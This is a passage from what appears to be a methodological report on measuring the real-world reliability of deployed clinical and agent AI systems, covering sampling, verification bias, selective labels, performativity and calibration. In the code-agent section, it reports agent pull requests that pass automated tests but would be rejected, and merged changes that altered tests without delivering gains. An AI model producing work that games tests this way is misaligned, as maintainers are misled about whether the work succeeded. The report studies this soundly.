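The easiest reference outcome is a later event that the site already records. Mount Sinai Health System in New York uses an Epic model to predict which patients will miss an appointment. Because Mount Sinai records who attends, Noori and colleagues could compare 2.9 million predictions with outcomes without having an expert judge them. The model's AUROC was 0.65. It predicted that 32% of patients would miss evening appointments, but 59% did.

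Routine records also take little extra work to collect, but they were created for another purpose. Ranjbar and Ravn note that diagnosis codes, a common stand-in for the final diagnosis, are often late and not always valid. If the ward counted only coded deteriorations and the coders missed 10 of the 40 events, correct alerts for those 10 would look false.

When the records don't show whether a prediction was correct, experts can adjudicate the case. Adjudicating every case would cost too much at most sites, so those sites need a sample. The sample should be random, because an error rate based on cases that drew complaints or were flagged by the system won't represent ordinary use. Nash and colleagues recommend random sampling for any system that clears X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals normally find reporting errors by comparing radiologists' readings, which they can't do when no radiologist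 reads the image. Sending radiologists a random selection of the X-rays that the system classified as normal would restore this check.

### The eye-screening programme in India

A screening programme in southern India has used random adjudicated samples for years. Aravind Eye Hospitals partnered with Google and its sister company Verily in 2018 to use ARDA, a system that checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. ARDA has screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. It refers patients to a specialist if it finds macular oedema (swelling in the centre of the retina) or at least moderate retinopathy, or if it cannot grade the photograph.

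*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports on 4,537 of these patients, with one photograph each, from 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. About once a quarter, the researchers drew roughly 400 photographs at random from everywhere the algorithm was in use, and the study covers those from Aravind. Three ophthalmologists, from a pool of 20 with US board certification, graded each photograph on a five-step severity scale. The study kept only photographs on which all three reached a consensus.

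| | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | All sight-threatening disease, including macular oedema |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gradable photographs | 3.7% | 10.1% |
| Sensitivity | 97.0% (92.6% to 99.2%) | 95.9% (93.0% to 97.4%) |
| Specificity | 96.4% (95.7% to 97.0%) | 94.9% (94.1% to 95.7%) |
| PPV | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| Patients with the disease whom ARDA did not refer | 0% | 3.7% |

ARDA graded four of the most serious cases as only moderate, which was still enough for a referral. The sensitivity is therefore 97%, even though every patient with severe or proliferative retinopathy was referred.

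The researchers sampled photographs regardless of ARDA's grade, so the ophthalmologists also examined patients whom ARDA had cleared. If the ophthalmologists had graded only the referred patients, the researchers could have calculated ARDA's PPV but not its sensitivity.

ARDA referred all 146 severe or proliferative cases in the sample, hence the zero in the table, but by Wilson's method the true share it fails to refer could be as high as 2.6%. Brant and colleagues estimate that ARDA has referred at least 22,200 such patients since 2019, and 2.6% of that number is nearly 600.

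Leaving out photographs without a consensus probably removed some of the hardest cases, which would make ARDA look better than it is. The sensitivity and specificity also cover only gradable photographs. ARDA could not grade 20.9% of photographs, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists, and among patients over 60 it could not grade 32.5%. Every patient whose photographs ARDA cannot grade gets a referral, which adds to the clinics' workload but does not lower the measured specificity. Since the ophthalmologists graded the same photographs as ARDA, they would have missed any disease outside the picture.

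The study is strong evidence that ARDA worked well across the programme, but much weaker evidence about any one site. Its 146 serious cases were spread across 45 sites, an average of about three each, so a clinic with a faulty camera could have missed half of its cases without visibly changing the total. Several of the researchers work at Google, but outside graders and random sampling leave less room for bias than if the company had chosen the cases itself.

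### Agreement with users

Users' reactions are quicker and easier to collect than outcomes, but they measure whether users consider an alert justified, not whether the predicted event occurred. If the ward's nurses consider 50 of the 100 alerts justified, the agreement rate is 50%, while the PPV is 24%. Reactions also leave out the 16 missed events in the 900 stays without an alert, because the nurses had no alert to react to.

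A user who rejects an output may also be wrong. At a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, MedLog recorded how clinicians responded to a model that warns when tetanus is getting worse. Noori and colleagues reviewed one patient's case and found five alerts that the clinician had dismissed or doubted, although the patient reached the most severe grade within six hours. Across all patients, clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about the most severe cases, perhaps because they could already see how ill the patient was. An ignored alert can therefore be false, overlooked or redundant.

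Agreement is even weaker evidence that the system was right if the user saw the output first, because the log also records agreement when the system's mistake persuades the user. In *Editing with AI* (2025), Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, either from scratch or by editing AI drafts. The drafts were mostly accurate, but the researchers saw signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the error, and the least experienced left it in. One such error is too few to estimate how often this happens, but an agreement rate would have counted the sixth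 physician's note as a success.

Omissions are especially easy to accept. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, explains that a reader has to notice something is missing, with no wrong statement on the page to prompt a correction.

Sites can make agreement between the user and the system more informative by asking for the user's judgement before showing the output. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of software that grades prostate biopsies, recommends logging whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the AI's result, and why. A diagnosis made without the AI is an independent opinion, but the pathologist and the system can still make the same mistake, which only later evidence can reveal.

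### Edited drafts

A written draft seldom has a single later event that proves it right or wrong, so sites look for substitutes, such as how much the user edits it. The University of California, Davis measured edits and errors when 31 physicians tried an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that the physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 drafts. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts and invented information in 11.5%, and judged that 19 (5.3%) had an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. The rating form took a median of 38 seconds to complete.

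The vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes. The median note had 9% of its words changed, and physicians left 15% of notes untouched. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, and differences in personal style could easily explain that range. If a heavy editor goes on holiday, the site's average will fall even though the drafts are no better. Taylor and colleagues had not yet tested whether the heavily edited notes were the ones with errors. The physicians' ratings of the drafts were also not independent, because they rated drafts from their own consultations.

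Other research suggests that the link is weak. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied edited notes from 30,000 consultations in more than 50 specialties. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contained at least one clinical change that the model's inputs did not support. For example, a doctor might add a test result that arrived after the conversation, which the model could not have included. They also separate clinical changes from formatting changes, and changes that most doctors would want from personal preferences. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that doctors also rewrite drafts to meet billing and legal requirements.

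A site can use the amount of editing to find drafts worth reviewing, but it needs experts to rate a random sample of drafts to estimate the error rate.

### Tests, merges and later changes to code

Software agents write changes to a program and submit them as pull requests, which the project's maintainers can merge into the main code or reject. Automated tests give a quick first result, which *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) checked against expert review. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, some for poor style and others because they did not fix the problem or broke other code.

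METR also gave the reviewers human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. The estimate of one half already allows for this. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to comments, so newer agents in normal use may do better. Even so, a site should not report its test pass rate as the share of acceptable changes.

A merge is not proof of success either. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 30 merged changes that agents had written to make software run more efficiently. Of these, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Maintainers merged up to 70% of changes from agents with a good record in the same project, compared with 31% to 37% from agents without one, so a merge partly reflects trust. All 30 re-run changes had altered a test, so they may not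 represent merged changes in general.

Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Maintainers gave no reason for 61% of the rejections that Qi and colleagues examined. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an analysis of rejected agent pull requests in which only 35.7% reflected a clear failure by the agent.

Sites can also count how much merged code developers later revert or rewrite. Here, too, the result depends on the unit of analysis. If an agent adds 100 lines and a developer later changes one, 99% of the lines survive, but the contribution as a whole is no longer intact. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares studies that counted lines, files, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests. One study found that human commits kept all their lines more often than agent commits. Another found that developers removed agent and human code at similar rates but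 corrected agent code about one and a half times as often as human code. A third found that later changes to AI-written files were most often extensions, which don't indicate an error. The log should therefore record why somebody changed the code, as well as when.

### Closed and reopened tickets

Customer service departments often count how many requests the system handles without staff, but this automation rate can be high even when a substantial number of answers are wrong. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a support agent's daily automation rate reached 84% to 88%, yet experts found errors in 1,644 of the 13,615 consultations they reviewed, or 12%. Most of these errors were probably minor, since the rate of critical errors in an earlier test was 0.7%.

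A customer returning with the same problem is better evidence that the first answer failed than a low satisfaction score, though some customers give up instead of returning. In a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) found that customers served only by the AI came back about as often as those served by staff but gave lower ratings, which the researchers attribute to the AI's style of communication. A site that relied on ratings alone would have concluded that the AI solved fewer problems.

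Expert review needs checking too, because reviewers differ in how strict they are. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent between March and August 2026. They treat each score as a sum:

score = agent's reliability at the time + reviewer's strictness or leniency + chance

Two reviewers who scored interviews from the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The stricter one joined in May and took about half of each batch, which would lower the average by roughly 0.4 standard deviations even if the agent stayed the same. The raw scores levelled off even though the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. Zhang and Esposito could correct for this because the log named the reviewer of each interview and both reviewers had worked on the same batches. The correction assumes that neither reviewer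 got harder interviews and that neither reviewer's strictness changed.

In support tickets, complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical issues, which also supports the finding that the agent improved. Like incident reports, the tickets can't be used to determine how often the agent still fails.

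## Missing outcomes and outcomes changed by the system

The ward's figures so far assume that the hospital learns the outcome of all 1,000 stays and that the alerts change none of those outcomes. In practice, staff look harder at patients who triggered an alert, so events that the system missed can go unrecorded. Staff also treat the patients who triggered an alert, and when treatment prevents the predicted event, a correct alert looks false.

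### Checking flagged cases more often

Suppose the ward can tell whether a patient deteriorated only by having an expert review the chart. It reviews all 100 alerts but has time for only a random 90 of the other 900 stays. The reviewers confirm the 24 correct alerts and find 2 missed events. Dividing 24 by the 26 events found gives a sensitivity of 92%.

That figure is far too high. The 90 charts are a tenth of the unflagged stays, so the 2 missed events represent about 20. The weighted estimate of sensitivity is 24/44, or 55%, which is close to the true 60%. The unweighted specificity is too low. Of the 164 non-events that the reviewers saw, 88 had no alert, which gives 54%, while the weighted estimate is 880/956, or 92%. The PPV is still correct because the reviewers checked every alert.

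Statisticians call this distortion verification bias. The general correction, inverse-probability weighting, counts each reviewed case as 1/π cases, where π is the probability that the site would review it:

sensitivity = (sum of 1/π over reviewed events that were flagged) ÷ (sum of 1/π over all reviewed events)

On the ward, π is 1 for stays with an alert and 0.1 for the rest, so the formula gives 24 ÷ (24 + 2 × 10).

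The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two missed events. By Wilson's method, finding 2 events in 90 charts is compatible with about 5 to 70 missed events in the 900 stays, so the sensitivity could be roughly 26% to 81%. If the reviewers had found no missed events, the naive sensitivity would be 100%, but there could still be 34 missed events in the charts they didn't read, which would make the sensitivity 41%.

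Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, tested this design on an algorithm that searches health records for breast cancer recurrence. Reviewers at Duke University had already read every chart, so the researchers knew that the algorithm found 63% of recurrences within three years among 2,503 patients. They then simulated 500 audits, each using only the flagged charts and a different random sample of 125 others. The estimates averaged 66%, but 95% of them fell between 45% and 87%. Weighting removes most of the bias, but the estimate from a single audit of this size can still be wrong by 20 percentage points or more.

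Missed events are more likely among unflagged patients with high scores. In simulations, reviewing more of these patients reduced the typical error by only about 4% on average, even when the scores predicted missed events well. On the Duke data, it did not consistently help.

Weighting also requires the site to know each case's probability of review, and no case can have a probability of zero. The choice of charts must not depend on the outcome, except through information the weights account for. If a nurse picks unflagged patients who looked ill, the sample will contain too many missed events, and multiplying them by ten will make the sensitivity look too low. Tang and colleagues simulated a mild preference of this kind and found that it lowered the sensitivity estimates and made their intervals less trustworthy. The method also assumes that the reviewers are right about every chart.

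Sometimes the flagged group is the one that goes unchecked. Some clinical AI systems use a second model, called an automated judge, to screen outputs before they reach anyone. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that clinicians review the outputs the judge rejected as well as those it accepted, since the judge's criteria may not cover some kinds of harm.

### Correcting records that nobody sampled at random

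Many sites have only old records, in which doctors decided whom to check. The usual correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, applies the event rate among checked cases to the unchecked ones:

sensitivity = n₁p₁ ÷ (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of checked cases in each group that had the event. For the ward, the formula gives 24/44, the same as weighting. If nobody has checked any unflagged cases, p₀ is unknown and the formula can't be used.

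*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies the formula to a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Doctors ordered angiography, the definitive but invasive test, for 30% of patients with a positive scan but only 3.5% of those with a negative one.

| Scan result | Disease found | No disease found | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
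| Positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Among only the checked patients, the scan's sensitivity is 97.5% and its specificity is 14%. The correction changes these to 82% and 59%. The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the five patients who had the disease despite a negative scan, and its 95% interval is 68% to 93%.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, the disease is as common in those who were checked as in those who weren't. Statisticians call such outcomes "missing at random", although the doctors' choices may be far from random. If doctors also consider a recorded factor, such as age, when deciding whom to check, the site can make the correction within each age group. For the heart scan, this raised the sensitivity slightly, to 84%.

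If doctors use unrecorded information to decide whom to send for angiography, the site needs a model of how they choose. One such model, which lets the chance of angiography depend on the disease itself, gives the scan a sensitivity of 71%. But it also implies that about half of all the patients had the disease, compared with 42% of those whom doctors checked, which would be odd if doctors were sending their most worrying patients for angiography. The records can't show which estimate is right because they lack outcomes for the patients nobody checked. A small random audit avoids this problem because the site knows how it chose the charts.

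### Outcomes hidden by a refusal

A hospital can usually review more charts to find missing outcomes, but a lender that refuses a loan can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail. If a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court can't learn whether the defendant would have returned for trial. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a hospital example, in which a diagnosis depends on a test that doctors didn't order.

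*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this problem at a company that made small loans, which D'Amour was advising. When the AI would have refused a loan that the loan officers made, repayment records showed whether the borrower defaulted. But there were no such records for people the officers had refused and the AI would have accepted. The company could therefore test whether the AI would avoid bad loans, but not whether it could safely lend to more people.

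One shortcut, the "known good-bad" approach, is to evaluate the model on approved applicants alone. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that this can be highly misleading, because the lender will use the model on everyone who applies. Weighting the approved applicants to resemble the refused ones helps only if the records include everything that influenced the officers' decisions and if some applicants similar to the refused ones were approved. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial. If none are released, weighting cannot make the released defendants represent them.

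A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how much a site can learn without such assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that leads to a recommendation for or against cash bail. The court gave judges the PSA in randomly selected hearings. For the 943 hearings without it, the researchers compared the judge's decision with the recommendation the PSA would have led to.

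| | PSA recommends release without cash bail | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases without cash bail | 510, outcome known | 195, outcome known |
| Judge requires cash bail | 89, outcome hidden | 149, outcome hidden |

In 238 cases, nobody knows what the defendant would have done if released without cash bail, so nobody can calculate the judges' error rate. Comparing the judges with the PSA is easier. In 149 of those cases the PSA also recommended cash bail, so the judges and the PSA were either both right or both wrong. That leaves 89 cases where they disagreed. If all 89 defendants would have offended, the judges were right 89 times and the PSA was wrong 89 times, and if none would have, the reverse is true. The difference in error rates therefore lies in a range 178/943, or 19 percentage points, wide, before the researchers use the other half of the trial to narrow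 it.

Estimating the effect of showing judges the PSA does not require such a range. Judges make visible errors when they release people who then offend, and hidden errors when they require cash bail from people who would not have offended if released. The number of hidden errors is the total number of defendants who would not have offended, minus the number of those defendants whom judges released. That total is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same, as a share of cases, with and without the PSA, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one error rate from the other. This works only if the PSA affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, so the judge must not tell them the score.

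Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not significantly improve judges' decisions. Even allowing for the hidden outcomes, following the PSA alone would have produced more errors than the judges made in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. These are interim results from one county, so results could differ for other courts and scores.

Without a trial, a site can still calculate the best and worst cases for the system's reliability. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) shows how to narrow that range using recorded characteristics and explicit assumptions. A lender could also approve a few refused applicants at random and accept the losses, but a court could hardly release defendants at random.

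### How a useful alert lowers its own score

On the ward, chart review can't recover an event that treatment prevented. Suppose nurses respond to all 24 correct alerts and treatment prevents 8 of the 24 deteriorations. The records then show 16 events among the 100 alerts, so the PPV falls from 24% to 16%. The sensitivity falls from 60% (24 of 40 events) to 50% (16 of 32). If treatment prevented all 24, both figures would be zero.

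A manager seeing these figures might conclude that the model had become less accurate and switch it off, even though it was as accurate as before and was preventing eight patients a month from deteriorating. A real loss of accuracy could produce the same counts. Retraining the model on these records would make its predictions worse, because it would learn to underestimate the risk for patients who now get high scores.

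Researchers call this effect, in which a prediction changes what it predicts, performativity. It can also make a system look better. To count a case as sepsis, Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of four health systems required a culture order and repeated antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert can prompt both, so some alerts may be counted as correct partly because of the care they prompted.

The size of the effect depends on what staff do, and *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates three steps that a site would need to record: whether the clinician uses the model, what treatment the clinician decides on, and whether the patient receives it. A patient who never receives a prescribed antibiotic can't benefit from it, so a log of accepted alerts will overstate how many outcomes the system could have changed.

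### What to monitor when treatment changes outcomes

Two papers by Feng and colleagues, who include researchers at the FDA, offer the most detailed methods for monitoring under these conditions. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. Doctors see the prediction and may schedule a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge. The model estimates the patient's risk both with and without the appointment.

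The recorded PPV mixes patients who had a follow-up appointment with patients who did not. Feng and colleagues replace it with the PPV under a fixed treatment, such as the share of flagged patients who would return if none of them had one. They do the same for negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who have no event. They compare three quantities that a hospital could monitor. The assumptions below apply when doctors choose the treatment as usual.

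| Quantity monitored | Assumptions | Data needed before monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Average PPV and NPV | The records include everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment | A period after launch to learn which patients doctors treat |
| PPV and NPV in chosen patient groups | The same | The same, plus starting values for each group |
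| Overconfident probabilities in any chosen group | The records include everything that influences both treatment and outcome | No such period |

To estimate PPV and NPV, the hospital weights each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received. If doctors schedule follow-up for 98 of 100 similar high-risk patients, each of the other two counts as 50 patients, so one unexpected outcome between them can change the estimate a lot. As doctors respond better to the model, fewer high-risk patients go untreated, which leaves less data for the estimate.

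The check for overconfidence doesn't use these weights. It looks for groups whose predicted risk is more extreme than their true risk by more than a chosen tolerance. A prediction of 80% is overconfident by 15 points if the true risk is 65%, and so is a prediction of 20% if the true risk is 35%. The hospital compares each outcome with the prediction for the treatment the patient received, so it doesn't have to estimate how likely the patient was to get it.

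The researchers simulated 12 settings in which the model suddenly deteriorated after 500 patients. They tracked each method with a control chart, which raises an alarm when errors build up faster than expected. The chart of the recorded PPV and NPV was the fastest when the model deteriorated for everyone, but one of the slowest in some other settings. The PPV had already fallen when doctors began using the model, so this chart's speed is not evidence of accuracy. Among the charts that allowed for treatment, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the deterioration.

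A hospital can also randomise follow-up appointments, which removes the concern about unrecorded reasons for treatment. In the simulations, this sped up detection only when the model deteriorated for patients who had a follow-up. It slowed detection when the model deteriorated for patients without one, because doctors had left most patients without a follow-up and randomisation made that group smaller.

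Feng and colleagues therefore favour the overconfidence check on ordinary records for this model. However, an alarm might come from a small group for which the model was badly calibrated from the start, so the hospital may need to recalibrate the model before using the check. The check also doesn't produce a PPV or sensitivity that staff could read in a reliability profile. The evidence for its speed comes from simulations, in which the researchers knew that the records contained everything the method needs.

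### Monitoring only untreated patients

Many models predict only what will happen under standard care, without extra treatment. For these models, a site could exclude everyone who received extra treatment, since the model has not changed the outcomes of the remaining patients. But the remaining patients mostly have low scores, so their overall error rate is not the error rate for all patients. Their error rate can also change just because doctors begin to trust the model more.

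*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) proves that the site can still detect a change by comparing untreated patients with the same predicted risk, if either of two assumptions holds.

One requirement is conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients with the same score and the same values of any other factors the site takes into account, doctors' decisions to treat must be unrelated to what would happen without treatment. This would hold if doctors treated everyone above a certain score with a fixed probability. It fails if they also base the decision on a sign of illness that the log doesn't record, such as the patient looking grey.

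The alternative is to assume that clinicians do treat sicker patients, but that the gap between the risk without treatment for all patients and the rate seen in untreated patients stays constant. Suppose 30% of the ward's patients with a certain score would deteriorate without treatment. Nurses treat those who look worst, and only 20% of the untreated patients deteriorate. If the untreated rate later rises to 28% and the gap is still 10 points, the risk without treatment has risen to 38%. The ward can detect this 8-point increase without knowing the size of the gap. But if nurses have simply become worse at spotting the sickest patients, the untreated rate will also rise, and the ward will wrongly attribute the rise to the model.

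In simulations, greater trust in the model generally delayed detection, because doctors treated more of the high-risk patients whose outcomes would have revealed the problem. When trust was high, a chart based on inverse-probability weighting never detected the deterioration, even though it used the true treatment probabilities. The new method still detected it in some simulations, though no better than a slower Bayesian alternative.

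Feng and colleagues also applied the method to records of nausea and vomiting after surgery in 2,434 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on patients from January 2018 to May 2019 and monitored patients from December 2019 onward, with limits set to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm. The alarm came in late 2020. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed both which patients had surgery and their general health. Any of these changes could explain the alarm, but the researchers could not tell which did. Because they simulated the monitoring on past records, they did not test how well the method works when doctors respond to the model's predictions.

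### Choosing a remedy

A random audit of unflagged cases is the obvious remedy for missing outcomes, because it takes staff time but puts no patient at risk. It can't recover the outcomes that treated patients would have had without treatment. Running the system before launch with its alerts hidden from staff gives a site a baseline that the alerts have not altered, and patients lose none of the care they already had. That baseline still reflects the treatment doctors give on their own judgement, and it becomes more out of date every month.

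After launch, the most direct way to get unaltered outcomes is to withhold the system's output for a random group of patients, called a hold-out set. If the ward suppressed alerts in a tenth of its stays, it would suppress about 120 alerts in a year, of which 29 would have been correct. The 95% interval for the PPV would run from 17% to 33%, no narrower than the interval from one month of complete, unaltered records. During that year, about ten patients whom treatment could have protected would deteriorate.

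*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that hospitals should still consider a hold-out set, a group of patients whose scores are withheld. Without one, they may have no good way to update a model as patients change, and everyone would eventually receive worse scores. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) is more cautious, arguing that better scores for other patients may not justify withholding them from some, particularly without informed consent, and that the risk of harm must be acceptable in each setting. It accepts that a hold-out set may be the only workable option where nobody records how staff respond to the scores.

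The 2022 paper also says that patients who were scored but not treated are not an adequate substitute for a hold-out set. This does not necessarily conflict with Feng and colleagues' approach, because the two have different aims. A hospital rebuilding a model needs to know the untreated risk of every kind of patient, including those doctors almost always treat. Following only the patients who remain untreated may be enough to detect that a model has deteriorated, provided the deterioration affects them too.

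A site can also estimate what would have happened without treatment. If good trials show that treatment averts a third of deteriorations, the ward can divide its 16 recorded correct alerts by two-thirds to recover the original 24. If the true share could be anything from a fifth to a half, the estimate ranges from 20 to 32, and the PPV from 20% to 32%. The calculation harms nobody, but its accuracy depends on how well the site knows the effect of treatment on its own patients.

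The ward can start with the low-risk options, which are logging treatments, auditing a random sample of unflagged stays and following untreated patients with similar scores. Withholding alerts is hard to defend once there is good evidence that they prevent serious harm, but easier to justify while their benefit is in doubt. It is also much easier to justify for a model that predicts missed appointments, because a patient in the hold-out set might lose only a reminder call.

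## Working out where the system is reliable

In a year, the ward alert fires 1,200 times, and 288 of those alerts are correct. If the hospital knows every outcome and treatment has not altered any, the PPV is 24%, with a 95% interval from 22% to 26%. That figure covers the whole hospital, but a nurse in oncology needs the figure for oncology. The hospital can get it by dividing the cases into groups, called cells, and calculating the same measures for each.

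| Department | Stays | Events | Alerts | Correct alerts | PPV (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | 6,000 | 280 | 600 | 168 | 28% (25% to 32%) |
| Surgery | 4,800 | 160 | 480 | 108 | 22.5% (19% to 26%) |
| Oncology | 1,200 | 40 | 120 | 12 | 10% (6% to 17%) |
| All | 12,000 | 480 | 1,200 | 288 | 24% (22% to 26%) |

The system also misses 28 of the 40 oncology events, so its sensitivity there is 30%, compared with 60% in general medicine.

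Cells can be score bands, departments, types of case or patient groups, as long as staff know the feature when the output appears. A profile divided by final diagnosis would be useless at the bedside, because staff don't know the diagnosis yet. Each added feature multiplies the number of cells. Four score bands, six departments, three age groups and two sexes make 144 cells, and the hospital's 480 events would leave about three in each. A site should therefore begin with a few divisions that it has reason to think will matter, and collect more outcomes or use other sites' data where cells have too few events.

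### One sepsis model in four parts of a hospital

*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* divides results in this way at Son Llàtzer, a 450-bed hospital in Palma de Mallorca. Its main model, BIAlert, combines many decision trees. The researchers compared it with four other machine-learning models and three fixed scores, including SIRS and NEWS, which doctors calculate from a few measurements such as heart rate and temperature. The data came from 203,755 patients admitted between 2014 and 2018. A specialist unit had adjudicated the sepsis cases within hours of detection. The researchers tested the models on patients not used in training.

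| | Emergency department | Surgical wards | Other medical wards | Critical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, BIAlert | 0.975 | 0.945 | 0.880 | 0.857 |
| AUROC, neural network | 0.940 | 0.885 | 0.792 | 0.586 |
| AUROC, SIRS | 0.867 | 0.745 | 0.699 | 0.569 |
| AUROC, NEWS | 0.792 | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.459 |
| BIAlert's sensitivity | 86.4% | 83.3% | 79.2% | 84.5% |
| BIAlert's specificity | 94.5% | 89.7% | 79.5% | 66.8% |
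| BIAlert's PPV | 75.7% | 71.2% | 68.7% | 87.5% |

Between the emergency department and critical care, AUROC fell by about 0.12 for BIAlert and the two other tree-based models, by 0.30 for SIRS and by 0.33 for NEWS. SIRS and NEWS are fixed scores, and they probably fell further because the measurements they use stopped being informative. SIRS uses temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white cell count, and none of the four differed significantly between septic and non-septic patients in intensive care. Of the 61 measurements studied, 58 differed significantly in the emergency department and 23 in intensive care, although the smaller number of patients in intensive care also makes real differences harder to detect.

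Machine learning did not guarantee stability, as the neural network lost 0.35, more than any fixed score. The comparison favours the models because the researchers trained them on this hospital's own patients, while the fixed scores are general-purpose rules. The critical care results are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.745 to 0.945 for BIAlert's AUROC.

BIAlert's PPV was highest in critical care, where its AUROC was lowest, because sepsis was common there. The PPV formula implies that about three-quarters of the episodes tested in critical care were septic, and 21% of those tested across the whole hospital. Only 5.4% of all episodes in the cohort involved sepsis. At that rate, BIAlert's sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 36% rather than the reported 73%. Readers can therefore rely more on the AUROCs to judge where BIAlert works than on the PPVs to estimate how many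 alerts would be correct in ordinary use.

### Checking the probabilities

A profile should also record whether the probabilities are right, since staff may treat "30% risk" as a fact about the patient. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio, the number of events divided by the number predicted. A ratio above 1 means the system understates risk on average.

The O:E ratio can be 1 even when most of the predicted probabilities are wrong. Suppose the ward system predicts 32 events among the month's 100 stays with an alert and 8 among the other 900. The predicted total of 40 matches the number that occurred, so the ratio is 1. But 24 events occurred in the first group and 16 in the second, so the system overstated the risk by a third for stays with an alert and understated it by half for the rest.

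The calibration slope measures this kind of error. It is the number b in a regression fitted to the outcomes:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the predicted probability

A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. If all stays within each of the ward's two groups had the same predicted risk, the slope would be 0.72.

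In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) give a real example with the same slope. They used 38,642 patients to test a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The O:E ratio was 1.01 and the slope was 0.72. The model overstated risk mainly for patients with predicted risks above 20%. A second model, which predicts the return of breast cancer, had the opposite problem, with a slope of 1.10 but an O:E ratio of 1.27.

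Riley and colleagues located the fault with a calibration curve, a smoothed line that plots the observed frequency of events against the predicted probability. Perfect predictions lie on the diagonal. They warn against plotting only a few grouped points. When they sorted the heart attack patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk, nine groups fell below 20% and the tenth averaged about 40%, so the points showed nothing about the highest predictions, where the error was largest.

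These errors need not affect how a model ranks patients. In Palma, BIAlert and a model called XGBoost had similar AUROCs, 0.957 and 0.954, but their calibration slopes were 0.94 and 0.67. A model that learns the right warning signs at a hospital where the event is common can rank patients correctly at a hospital where it is rarer, but overstate every risk. Recalibration, which replaces each probability with the one the fitted regression gives, can often repair this. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, and its calibration curve moved closer to the diagonal. This kind of recalibration leaves the order of patients unchanged, so it can't improve a poor ranking.

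Calibration can also differ between cells. The Palma study reports it only for the whole hospital, so a critical care doctor there can't tell from the slope of 0.94 whether BIAlert's probabilities are right in critical care.

### Setting the requirement

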